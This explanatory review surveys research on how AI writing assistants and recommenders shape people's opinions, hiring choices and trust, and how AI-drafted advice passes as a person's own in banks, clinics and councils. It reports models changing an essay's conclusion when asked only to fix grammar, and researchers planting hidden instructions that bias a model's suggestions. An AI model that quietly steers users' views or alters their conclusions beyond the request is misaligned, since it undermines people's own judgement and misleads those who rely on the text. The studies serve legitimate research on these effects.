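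Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work if it appeared alongside the suggestions. Röttger and colleagues tested something close to that. Their warning appeared just before people edited the AI's paragraph and again just before they chose between that paragraph and their own, and it was ineffective. But it described AI's general tendencies and didn't point to anything in the paragraph on the screen.

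Warnings have worked in other settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who classified tissue samples with a biased AI picked up less of its bias if they had been told it could make mistakes. A wary person knows what to check in that task because each sample has a correct classification, but an essay on fracking has no correct answer to check against. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a warning about political bias also made a chatbot less persuasive, perhaps because it's obvious in a conversation which words are the chatbot's.

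Even a writer who knows at the time which ideas came from AI may soon forget. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each one. They used a chatbot for the idea, the sentence, both or neither. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

Participants were worst at identifying the source of an idea when the chatbot had supplied it and they had written the sentence themselves. The odds of a correct answer were 95% lower than when they had come up with the idea and written the sentence. If people were right about 19 in 20 ideas from wholly unaided work, that drop would leave them right slightly less than half the time. Reactive writing also tends to produce AI ideas in the writer's own words. Participants overestimated their accuracy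 too, so an analyst who fills in a disclosure form a week after drafting could give a confident but wrong answer.

### Choosing job candidates with a biased AI

An AI can also steer a decision without writing any of the text. Many employers use software to recommend applicants and rely on a person to catch its mistakes. According to a survey mentioned in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organizations that use AI hiring tools don't reject applicants without human review.

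Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well that review works when the recommendations are racially biased. They had 528 people screen applicants for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Each time, participants saw the résumés of four equally qualified men, two white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one unqualified candidate. They had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two men from one group and one from the other.

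Participants first chose without AI, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The AI was simulated, but Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on tests of three real models. The severely biased AI recommended only white candidates or only non-white ones. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that favoured white candidates and the estimated percentage of participants' choices with a white majority.

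| AI's recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3 | – | 41.4 |
| Neutral | 50.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 26.3 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100 | 90.4 | 100 | 84.8 |
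| Severe bias for non-white candidates | 0 | 9.3 | 0 | 13.8 |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices matched its rates so closely that the differences could be due to chance. When it was severely biased, their choices agreed with the AI's 85% to 91% of the time. Even among people who called the AI's recommendations poor, a severe bias against white candidates for high-status jobs reduced the chance that they chose mostly white candidates by about 45 percentage points.

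In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (2025), Wilson and Caliskan treat these results as evidence that AI can stop people from deciding for themselves. A milder reading is that participants sensibly used the AI as a tie-breaker to finish in four minutes, since the four qualified candidates were equally good and there was no strong reason to prefer any of them. Anyone who accepted both picks of a severely biased AI automatically ended up with the majority it favoured. The experiment didn't test whether people would pass over a better candidate, or whether their views on race had changed.

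On either reading, the AI's bias affected the participants' choices. Each participant saw a severely biased recommendation only once, and a single shortlist of two white men doesn't look like discrimination. An employer would have to compare many shortlists to find the pattern, and the hiring managers' reasons for each choice might all be respectable.

Other experiments found influence in the same direction, but not always of the same strength. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* found that recommendations could strengthen or reverse people's gender-stereotyped choices, including when ChatGPT delivered the bias in written character descriptions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people first judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer.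 They changed their judgment in only 32.7% of the cases where the AI disagreed. They had already committed to an answer, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants saw the recommendations alongside the résumés.

### Assistants without a deliberate slant

The analyst's chatbot probably has no hidden instruction to argue for long bridge closures. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave their model a strong bias to see what such a tool could do. With one hidden instruction at the start, the model's suggestions still tended to agree with writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before each writer's latest sentence. An ordinary autocomplete may therefore reinforce a writer's opinion more often than it reverses it.

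Röttger and colleagues collected political paragraphs from ordinary models, and readers found them more extreme and confident than the writers' own. When writers preferred the AI's paragraph, they said 52% of the time that it reflected their opinion better than the one they had just written. The AI may have expressed their view well, or reading its paragraph may have already nudged that view.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found a shift in the opposite direction. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and offered 55 of them an ordinary chatbot. Essays by those who used it heavily were 69% more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without it. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

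The two results may differ because people gave the model different inputs. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, the model always received the writer's position, at least as a rating, and sharpened it. A model that receives only a question is more likely to set out both sides. In either case, the text can express more or less certainty than the writer feels.

An AI model can change a text's conclusion even when asked for small corrections. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models edit student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that perhaps America wasn't ready for the cars, because the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. A model asked only to correct the grammar wrote instead that America wasn't ready until it could introduce them efficiently, which made the conclusion about when to have the cars rather than whether to have them.

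These studies of ordinary models mainly examined texts, and there is less evidence on what the writers go on to believe. The closest evidence comes from conversations in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), where people's opinions shifted after they talked to a voice model that hadn't been instructed to persuade them. The effect was stronger among those who initially disagreed with the model. Bhat and colleagues expect that ordinary assistants also interrupt people's thinking, but caution that the persuasive effect may depend on the slant.

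### How long the shift lasts, and whether expertise protects

The autocomplete experiments measured opinions soon after people finished writing, so nobody knows how long the shift lasts. Studies of deliberately persuasive chatbots give a rough idea. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an effect of 12.9 percentage points fell to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months.

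Even a short-lived shift in opinion would be enough to affect a decision. The analyst may return to her old view within a few months, but the council votes on the report she wrote while she held the new view.

Most participants in the writing experiments were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and professionals who know the subject might be harder to sway. Requarth (2026) doubts this in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, arguing that an expert can spot a wrong suggestion without noticing that the AI has changed which problems she is thinking about. He cites an experiment in which a manipulated asking price swayed estate agents as much as it swayed students, though the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. But he notes that nobody has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts.

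Hiring experience made no detectable difference in the study by Wilson and colleagues, but that analysis was exploratory and most participants had little such experience. Abdulhai and colleagues provide some evidence about specialists at work from reviews of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. The conference forbade reviewers from generating reviews with AI, but a detector classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. Where a paper had one such review and one written by a person, the AI-generated review gave a score about one point higher on average and put less weight on whether the research was clear and significant. The reviewers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so it may have made them more generous, or more generous reviewers may have been more likely to use it.

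## What happens when AI-assisted advice is presented as a person's own

The analyst knew that she had consulted a model, but the bridge report reaches the council under the chief engineer's name, and the councillors take its figures and wording for the department's own work. They see a human name where an AI's might have been, and they read text that a model wrote or shaped. Researchers have mostly studied these two changes separately, by giving people the same advice under different names or different text under the same name.

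### Bankers, an AI and 130 customers

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested the effect of the name attached to advice at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in other people's personal loans. The AI, a neural network trained on about a million past loans, used seven facts about a loan, such as the interest rate and the borrower's income, to predict whether the borrower would default. It was right about 73% of the time.

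In September 2021, 27 of the bank's advisers each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's risk rating for each one, and then gave a final rating and a recommendation. The average gap between their ratings and the AI's shrank from 1.4 steps to 0.9 on a seven-step scale. They had moved about a third of the way toward the AI, much like the judges in advice experiments. Their final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time.

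Research assistants then approached customers at two branches. They gave each customer €10 for taking part and €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. Customers made a choice about every loan, saw advice and chose again. The loans were real but had already ended, so the researchers knew which borrowers had defaulted. A lottery picked 20 customers, who received the proceeds of one of their decisions, €107.65 on average. Nobody risked their own savings, and most customers earned only the fee.

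The researchers randomly assigned each customer to one of three groups. The first group got the AI's advice. The second got the bankers' final advice and was told that a bank manager had worked with an AI and had the last word. The third got the same bankers' advice, but its description mentioned only the manager, which put these customers in roughly the councillors' position.

| Source as described to customers | Customers | Followed the advice on the four loans where AI and bankers agreed completely | Difference from "banker with AI" on all ten loans, after adjustment |
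|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 45 | 68.3% | 15.5 points lower (95% interval 6.5 to 24.5 lower) |
| Banker with AI | 42 | 79.2% | – |
| Banker, AI not mentioned | 43 | not reported | 5.4 points higher (1.9 lower to 12.7 higher) |

Involving a banker clearly made customers more likely to follow the advice. Mentioning the AI alongside the banker made no statistically significant difference. The intervals were calculated from the standard errors that Yang and colleagues report.

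That doesn't rule out a modest difference. The best single estimate is that hiding the AI raised customers' reliance on the advice by 5 points, but the interval runs from a slight decrease to an increase of almost 13 points. With so few customers, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a gap only if it was about 10 points or more. A bank with many thousands of customers would care about a 5-point effect.

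None of the bankers worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether customers prefer AI-assisted advice to advice from an unaided banker. The researchers considered a fourth group, which would have received the bankers' advice without learning that a banker was involved, but decided this would be ethically risky because the bankers had made the final decisions.

### Why the banker made a difference

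The three descriptions differed in more than the adviser's identity. Both groups with a banker read that the manager's commission gave him or her no incentive to mislead them. Customers who got the AI's advice read no such assurance, but did read that the AI had caught 70% of defaulting borrowers in a test. The assurance about commission may therefore account for part of the 15.5 points.

An online follow-up in 2024 removed most of these differences. Yang and colleagues recruited 100 German speakers and analysed the decisions of 87, who saw the same ten loans. Everyone received identical advice and learned that the adviser was right in about 70% of cases. People followed the advice 71% of the time when it came from a banker with an AI and 65% when it came from an AI alone. After adjustment, the gap was 7.1 points (95% interval 1.2 to 13.0), about half the estimate from the bank, though the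 two estimates are compatible. The follow-up had no group with a hidden AI, so it can't show whether hiding one matters.

The researchers conclude that the banker's presence reassured people emotionally but did not make the advice seem more accurate. Before they learned who would advise them, participants expected a banker to be right 65% of the time, an AI 69% and a banker with an AI 76%, but these expectations didn't predict who followed the advice. The banker's effect was also larger among people unsure of their first decisions (10.6 points) than among the more confident (2.0 points).

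This explanation is plausible but not well established. People who felt comfortable relying on their adviser followed the advice more, but they reported that comfort after making their decisions, and someone who has just followed advice is likely to feel comfortable with it. The test of the competing explanation, that a banker seems more competent, was weak because answers to the three questions about the adviser's expertise were so inconsistent with each other that the researchers dropped one question.

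### What the extra reliance was worth

According to Yang and colleagues, customers' final payoffs were about 45% higher with a banker and an AI than with an AI alone. The researchers compared the logarithms of the payoffs, so this figure doesn't mean that customers ended up with 45% more money. A repaid loan was worth €100 plus several years of interest, a defaulted loan was worth nothing, and a customer who didn't invest kept the €100. The researchers added €1 to each amount because zero has no logarithm.

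On that scale, a customer who avoids a defaulting loan scores ln(101) = 4.6 instead of ln(1) = 0. Doubling €100 by choosing a good loan adds only about 0.7. The 45% therefore mainly reflects avoided total losses, and the effect came almost entirely from the riskier loans.

Based on the published details of the ten loans, a customer who followed every recommendation would have averaged about €107 per loan with the AI's advice and €111 with the bankers'. Someone who ignored all advice and invested in everything would have averaged about €112. Across the three groups, the average payoff fell from €115 before the advice to €111 after it, but payoffs also varied less. The advice seems to have made customers more careful, which many savers would want.

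### Readers who take AI text for a person's own words

The bank's customers received only a recommendation and a risk rating. Most official documents also contain prose, which can affect readers regardless of whose name is on it. Röttger and colleagues measured that effect using the political paragraphs described earlier, whose writers had usually left the AI's version unedited.

In the same study, 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities, with no mention of AI. The researchers left out the 16% of cases in which writers clearly preferred their own paragraph, since people would be unlikely to send those AI versions. Readers found the AI-assisted paragraphs more confident, more extreme and much more informative (by 23.4 points out of 100). The odds that they placed a writer in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as great when the paragraph was AI-assisted, and the odds that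 they placed the writer in a higher income bracket were 4.4 times as great.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that the impressions were less accurate when the writers had used AI. Even if AI made the paragraphs better written, it did not seem to make them convey the writers' views more faithfully.

The change was greatest for hesitant writers. People whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for confidence seemed 18.3 points more confident with AI, while those at the 90th percentile gained only 2.6 points. Tone therefore becomes a less reliable way for readers to tell a firm opinion from a tentative one. If the analyst is unsure of her 48 weeks, her own draft might show it, but a model's version could sound as if it came from an engineer with long experience of closing bridges.

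Drafting a full paragraph first and using AI to polish it seems to halve the distortion in readers' ratings. When the model received only a number showing how strongly the person agreed with a proposal, ratings shifted by an average of 10.5 points across 20 qualities, each rated out of 100. Giving the model bullet points barely reduced the shift, to 10.2. The shift fell to 6.0 when the model improved the person's full paragraph, and to 4.8 when it rewrote the paragraph.

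### Whether the difference changes what readers do

Röttger and colleagues used a trust game with 802 new readers to test whether impressions of a writer, such as how confident the writer sounds, change how readers act. Each reader received 20p, read a paragraph and decided how much to send to its author. The researchers told readers that the author would get three times that amount and could return some of it, so a reader who expects the author to be fair should send more. Readers sent 1.56p more, about 8% of the 20p, when the paragraph was AI-assisted.

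Another 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political proposals out of 100, before and after reading a paragraph about each. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved their ratings 1.41 points further toward the writer's position than the writers' own paragraphs did.

Both effects depended on how much the AI had changed the impression the writer made. The researchers picked 200 pairs of paragraphs with little distortion and 200 with a lot. The AI version earned only 0.58p more trust and was no more persuasive when there was little distortion, but it earned 2.49p more trust and moved readers by an extra 2.87 points when there was a lot.

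Röttger and colleagues suggest that distortion itself drives the effects. They may be right, but they didn't assign distortion at random, and AI changes weak writing most. The high-distortion pairs therefore probably include many poor human paragraphs, and readers may just have favored clear writing. The two overall averages also mix extreme cases, so they don't describe a typical paragraph.

No reader in either experiment learned about the AI, so the results show what happens when AI text passes as a person's own, but not how much of the effect would remain if readers knew.

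*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) provides some evidence from legal advice. In three experiments, 288 people were given advice on traffic, planning and property law. They were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but there was no significant difference when they did. Disclosing the source may have removed an advantage that came from the AI's text itself, although a non-significant result can't prove that it did.

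People in the third of those experiments could tell the two sources apart only a little better than chance. Given one text from each source, they would have ranked the pair correctly about 59% of the time. That is too inaccurate for readers to rely on their own judgment when a document has no label.

### Warning the writer or changing the model

Röttger and colleagues warned writers that AI text could change the impression they gave readers, but the warnings made no reliable difference, even though writers seem well placed to correct a wrong impression before anyone else sees the text. This was true whether the warnings described changes that writers disliked, such as seeming more extreme, changes they welcomed, such as seeming clearer, or both.

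The researchers then tried to fix the model's output in an experiment with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. They focused on its tendency to make writers seem more extreme, because writers particularly disliked this. In this experiment, the model always worked from bullet points. Without correction, it made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. With a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance, the figure was 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

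A more elaborate method worked better, reducing the distortion to 3.4 points, less than half the original figure. The researchers trained one model to predict how extreme readers would find an AI paragraph, and another to predict from the writer's bullet points how extreme they would find the writer's own version. The writing assistant then produced several candidate paragraphs, and the system chose the one whose predicted rating was closest to the one predicted for the writer's own version. It penalised paragraphs that were too extreme more heavily than ones that were too moderate.

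The writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own 48.8% of the time with the correction, compared with 58.9% without it. Paragraphs that seem more extreme also tend to seem more confident and clearer, so the correction reduced the AI's effect on those qualities by about 27% each. A company that sold the more faithful assistant would give customers text they were less likely to choose. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to make the correction unless someone finds a way to separate the effect on extremity from the effect on confidence and clarity.

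These results come from three models available in mid-2025, and newer models may distort differently. But all three shifted readers' impressions in the same directions, so the problem probably isn't specific to one company's product.

### An expert's label on AI-style advice

People can also attach a human name to advice that still reads like a machine's. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 US adults short stories about people facing financial decisions, such as whether to pay off a debt, each paired with advice. They varied the style of the advice and its label independently.

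For every story, the researchers prepared one recommendation in three styles, with the same facts, figures and core reasoning. The AI version was impersonal and worked through conditions, the expert version was professional and appealed to principles, and the forum version was chatty and drew on experience. Some participants saw the correct label, some saw none and some saw a wrong one. Everyone rated the advice on ten seven-point scales.

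AI-style advice labeled "Certified Financial Planner" scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than the same advice with no label, both for overall quality and for fit with the person's situation. This is a fairly large effect for a few words at the top of a text, but it applies to two of the ten ratings and comes from an analysis that Kapadia and colleagues call descriptive.

The main analysis combined the planner and forum labels. Compared with no label, a wrong label raised ratings of AI-style advice by 0.35 points for fit and 0.40 points for quality on the seven-point scale. People's stated intentions to trust and follow the advice also rose, but not reliably.

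The correct label, "AI Financial Assistant", also raised the ratings, by 0.33 points for fit and a statistically uncertain 0.30 for quality. The difference between the wrong and correct labels was only about 0.02 points for fit and 0.10 for quality. Readers may have responded at least as much to having a label as to its naming a human. The combined analysis could hide a larger benefit from the planner label alone, but the 0.47 figure isn't evidence of this, because it compares an expert label with no label.

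Even without a label, participants preferred the expert-style version to the AI-style version on eight of the ten ratings, by up to 0.60 standard deviations. The researchers produced all three styles from their own drafting and prompting instructions, so no real planner wrote the expert-style version. If the result extends to real reports, an official who rewrites AI advice in her profession's usual style could gain credibility from the style as well as from her name.

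### When a doctor's name helps and when it doesn't

The bank's customers relied more on an AI's advice when they knew a banker had been involved. Medical experiments don't consistently show this benefit from adding a human. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two studies with 2,280 people in total. Everyone read the same answers to patients' questions, which ChatGPT had drafted and a doctor had edited. The researchers attributed the answers to a doctor, an AI or a doctor working with an AI.

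People rated the answers as more reliable and more empathetic when the label named only the doctor, even though the accurate label was "human + AI". In the second study, they were also more willing to follow the advice under the doctor-only label, by at least 0.31 standard deviations compared with either label that mentioned AI. Adding a doctor to the AI label did not reliably change these ratings.

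*Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites evidence of a similar pattern in emotional support. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin and colleagues found that identical AI replies seemed more empathetic and supportive when people thought a human had written them.

Both the bank and the medical estimates suggest that people rely more on advice when the AI goes unmentioned. The bank experiment was too small to detect a modest effect, so the two sets of results conflict less on this point than they first appear to. They do conflict on whether adding a professional makes advice more convincing when people know it came from AI.

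One possible reason is that people care how the professional used the AI. The bank told customers that the manager had made the final decision and wasn't bound by the AI. In the second study by Reis and colleagues, the combined source was a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised, which makes the doctor sound more like an editor.

Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*. In two experiments, 489 and 570 people in Germany imagined visits to an eye doctor. They trusted the doctor's decision less when an AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features in an image (average ratings of 5.00 and 5.37 out of 7 in the first experiment).

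The second experiment varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. The AI's suggested diagnosis reduced trust when the doctor viewed it together with the images, but not when she had assessed the images first. Participants' willingness to follow the advice did not change reliably in either experiment.

If a chief engineer's report to councillors leaves out the AI model she used, they can't tell whether she made her own estimate before she saw the model's figure or only corrected a draft that already contained it. But she has a reason to leave the model out. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent and trustworthy when the description mentioned any use of AI, even for administration.

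### Investments, pence and ratings

The experiments differ in how much people could lose by relying on bad advice and in whether they compare a hidden AI with a disclosed one.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, bank | Description of the same bankers' advice | Invested money from the researchers, with a lottery for payment | 5.4 points more reliance with the AI hidden, possibly due to chance |
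| Röttger and colleagues, trust game | Own text or AI-assisted text, with AI never mentioned | Sent part of 20p to the author | 1.56p more for AI-assisted text |
| Röttger and colleagues, persuasion | Own text or AI-assisted text, with AI never mentioned | Rated their opinions before and after | 1.41 points more persuasion out of 100 |
| Kapadia and colleagues | Style and label of the same advice | Rated advice to fictional people | 0.47 standard deviations better with an expert label than with none, on two ratings |
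| Reis and colleagues | Label on the same medical advice | Rated advice to fictional patients | At least 0.31 standard deviations more willingness to follow with the AI hidden |

The bank experiment comes closest to a real decision. Customers met the researchers at their own branch, chose between investing and keeping money, and could end up with nothing. It also compares a hidden AI directly with a disclosed one, but that comparison is imprecise because it includes only 85 customers.

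The trust game involved real money too, but a reader who misjudged an author lost at most 20p. The amount the reader sent also measures whether the author seems fair, which isn't the same as whether a report's figures seem right. A council could believe an engineer is honest and still ask for a second estimate.

The label experiments are larger and better controlled, but their participants rate advice given to someone else, and ratings can change when behaviour doesn't. In the second study by Reis and colleagues, people could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19% did so in each case, whether the service was presented as a doctor's or an AI's, despite the lower ratings for the AI. Saving a link isn't the same as following medical advice, but the result is a reason for caution about treating a rating as a decision.

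Together, the experiments make it likely that presenting AI text as a person's own raises reliance somewhat, at least when the text is better than what the person would have written. The separate effect of removing the AI's name is less certain. It seems to exist for medical advice, but at the bank it could range from slightly negative to nearly as large as the effect of adding a banker.

### Human endorsement as a help to good advice

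The bank's results also support a more favourable view of having a person deliver AI advice. HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), a press release from the business school where two of the researchers work, presents the banker as giving customers the confidence to accept useful advice. People usually give advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. If a frightened saver would ignore a sound recommendation from an AI but accepts it from a banker, the banker has helped even without improving the recommendation.

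Whether this works depends on how often the advice is right in the cases where endorsement changes someone's mind. For a yes-or-no decision, every extra choice that matches the advice is either a mistake corrected or a mistake introduced, so:

net gain in correct decisions = extra matching decisions × (2p − 1)

The banker's involvement added about 15.5 matching decisions per 100, and p is the share of those extra decisions on which the advice is right. If p were 0.7, customers would make 6.2 more correct decisions per 100. At 0.5 there would be no gain, and at 0.4 they would make 3.1 more mistakes. An adviser who is right 70% of the time overall may be right less often on the decisions where customers would have chosen differently, because those are often the hard ones.

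Readers can't be relied on to reject bad advice themselves. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who didn't know the source found inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and were similarly willing to act on them. A professional who checks the advice could protect readers, but Yang and colleagues accept that a professional's involvement could also lead customers to follow poor advice more often.

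The professionals at the bank did check the AI's ratings. They had an incentive to be accurate, formed a view before seeing the AI's rating and often disagreed with it. Yet their final recommendations were about 3 points less accurate than the AI's on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Customers still followed the bankers more closely than the AI. The chief engineer's signature could similarly make the council more likely to follow an estimate, whether she spent a week on it or ten minutes on the summary.

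## How organizations lose track of where a conclusion came from

The council knows from the chief engineer's signature who is responsible for the 48-week figure, but not how anyone arrived at it. Large organizations separated decision-makers from the evidence long before they had language models, and this way of working partly explains hidden AI use.

### Passing on the conclusion without the evidence

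James March and Herbert Simon called this process uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993; first published in 1958). It happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The analyst has inspection records, an email from a contractor and her notes on two past closures. Her department head gets a number and a paragraph. He can't redo her reasoning from those, so he has to decide how much to trust her.

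March and Simon don't treat this as a malfunction. Nobody could run a city if every councillor had to read every inspection record. People who work together also need to plan around the same figures, as when the bus company, the police and the contractor need a single closure date. So the organization gives one office's estimate official status, and everyone else treats it as a fact. That office gains influence because the people who use its estimate can't easily dispute it.

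This is a theory, not a measurement, and it assumes that someone near the start has seen the evidence. That may no longer be true when the conclusion comes from a language model. The analyst gets the conclusion, perhaps with reasons, but doesn't see the past projects it rests on, if there were any. Like her department head, she has a conclusion without having seen the evidence for it, and if he asks for her working, she can only show him the chat.

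### Information laundering and agency laundering

Money launderers pass dirty money through legitimate businesses to hide where it came from. Several scholars have applied the term "laundering" to claims and decisions.

Klein's *Hate Speech in the Information Age* uses a theory of information laundering to explain how hate groups win acceptance online. Their claims pass through search engines, political blogs and social networks, and gain credibility by association. Someone looking for information can end up on a hate site designed to look educational or scientific. Intermediaries may help spread the claims without knowing it, but the movements do so deliberately.

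In an office, the figure gains authority with each name added to it, even if the analyst, her department head and the chief engineer all act in good faith. The starting material also differs, because hate speech is objectionable before anyone launders it, while the model's estimate of 60 weeks might be right.

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe another kind of laundering in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). A person launders her agency when she hands a decision to a technology or process and lets it shield her from having to account for bad results. Their examples include algorithms that evaluate schoolteachers and risk scores used in criminal sentencing.

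In agency laundering, the technology has to be visible so that the official can attribute the decision to it. Hidden AI use is closer to the reverse, because the software's work is attributed to a person. The same decision can involve both, though. While the repair goes well, the department presents the 48-week estimate as its own. When the café owner sues, somebody may point out that the estimate came from the software.

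Klein offers a theory, and Rubel, Castro and Pham offer a moral argument. Neither gives any idea of how often laundering happens.

### How citations made a weak claim look established

The most detailed measurement of how a claim gains authority through repetition comes from medicine, and no AI was involved. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the claim that in sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce and are injured by β-amyloid, a protein best known for building up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. He collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that made a statement about this and recorded which papers each one cited in support, for a total of 675 citations.

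Ten of the papers contained experimental data on whether the protein and its precursors are abnormally present in these patients' muscle. Four supported the claim, but they all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. For example, three independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in each of the other seven, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres.

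Later authors mostly ignored the six papers with unfavourable results, and nobody published a rebuttal of them. Of the 214 citations to the ten papers, 94% went to the four supporting ones. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supporting four, so authors seem to have passed over the six because of their findings, not because they came from a rival group. When Greenberg simulated a literature in which authors cited both sides, five of the six also became authorities.

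Review articles caused much of the problem. Greenberg counted the chains of citations linking the papers and found that 63% ran through a single review that contained no new data. Four reviews by one research group accounted for 95%. These reviews played roughly the same role as the department head's two-page summary in the bridge example, which everyone afterwards reads, while hardly anyone reads what it was based on.

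The wording also became more certain. One paper had proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, but a later paper cited it and stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Nine of the 37 citations for this idea about timing led to papers that didn't discuss timing. Greenberg also obtained nine grant proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found biased citation or invented support in eight.

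The study has limits, some of which Greenberg acknowledges. He ran no experiments to test whether the claim is true. He measured a paper's authority with an algorithm like those that rank web pages, and didn't ask neurologists what they believed. Some of the numbers also sound more dramatic than they are. Between 1996 and 2007 supporting citations grew sevenfold and supporting chains 777-fold, but a new paper inherits every chain of every paper it cites, so chains multiply quickly even when a literature grows at an ordinary pace. Greenberg also studied only one claim, which he picked himself, so his results show that citation can turn a guess into a fact in peer-reviewed science, but not that this happens often.

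### Where the source drops out of a document

An office can lose track of a conclusion's source in an afternoon. The loss may begin when an analyst puts the model's answer into her own words. "Probably 50 to 70 weeks, depending on the state of the deck" becomes "about 60 weeks," which omits the range and the condition. She may also forget that the estimate came from the model, since Zindulka and colleagues found that people were worst at remembering the source of ideas that a chatbot had supplied and they had phrased themselves.

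Paraphrasing can make a claim inaccurate even when the writer has no reason to distort it. Ten days after Greenberg's paper appeared, The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, described it as a study of the belief that β-amyloid injures the muscles of Alzheimer's patients. The paper is about patients with a different disease, and mentions Alzheimer's only because the protein is best known from it.

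Summaries leave things out by design. In *The invisible hand of generative AI*, Cristofaro, Bañón-Gomis and Giardino (2026) collected written accounts from 120 managers at small and medium-sized Italian firms who regularly used generative AI in decisions. Managers worried that caveats, dissent and weak but important signals disappeared when AI condensed their material. One wrote that the tidier a summary is, the more easily people forget what it left out. Another said the first framing of a problem usually shapes the whole discussion unless someone challenges it. A third kept a "why-not" log of the framings and options the firm had rejected.

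When two people's drafts are merged into one document, any note about sources has to be attached to the right sentences. Suppose the analyst wrote the section on the schedule with AI, a colleague wrote the section on traffic without it, and an editor merged the two and evened out the style. A general note that "AI assisted with this report" is too broad, because it also covers the colleague's work. If the editor drops the note for that reason, readers can't tell that AI was used at all. One firm in the Italian study avoided this by recording where every claim in a decision memo came from, which takes more work than a note on the cover but still works after drafts are merged.

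Sign-off replaces many contributors with one name. Some of the managers saw a risk that an AI-generated ranking would become the official reason for a choice without anyone deciding that it should. "We prevent delegated authorship by requiring humans to write the 'because' section," one of them wrote. The rule is sensible, but a manager in a hurry can ask the AI to write that section too, or write a good one herself for a conclusion she took from the ranking.

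After sign-off, other people cite the signed document. A consultant who writes "according to the city's engineering department, the closure will take 48 weeks" is correct, but gives his readers no way to learn about the model. An honest citation can also hide an intermediary by omitting it. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* studies authors who learn about a paper from a second paper but cite only the original. Someone who takes a finding from a chatbot's summary and cites the real study it mentions, perhaps without ever opening it, does much the same.

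The accounts that Cristofaro and colleagues gathered show where managers see sources disappear, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The researchers chose firms that already used AI heavily, heard from one manager in each, and had no prompts or logs to check the accounts against. They warn that managers may have described their safeguards as more consistent than they are.

### When a signed document becomes AI input

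Suppose two years later another analyst in the same department has to estimate how long another bridge will be closed. She uses an AI tool that searches the city's archive, and it returns 48 weeks with a link to a signed engineering report. The answer is very well sourced compared with most AI answers, but she has no way of knowing that an earlier model helped produce the figure. Unless someone added the actual length of the closure to the file, she may not notice that 48 weeks was a forecast.

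She might then ask a chatbot for a second opinion and get a figure close to 48. If the chatbot's model is related to the one her predecessor used, the two figures agree partly because they have a common source. Everett and colleagues saw a version of this problem when their medical AI repeated the diagnoses that doctors had just typed in.

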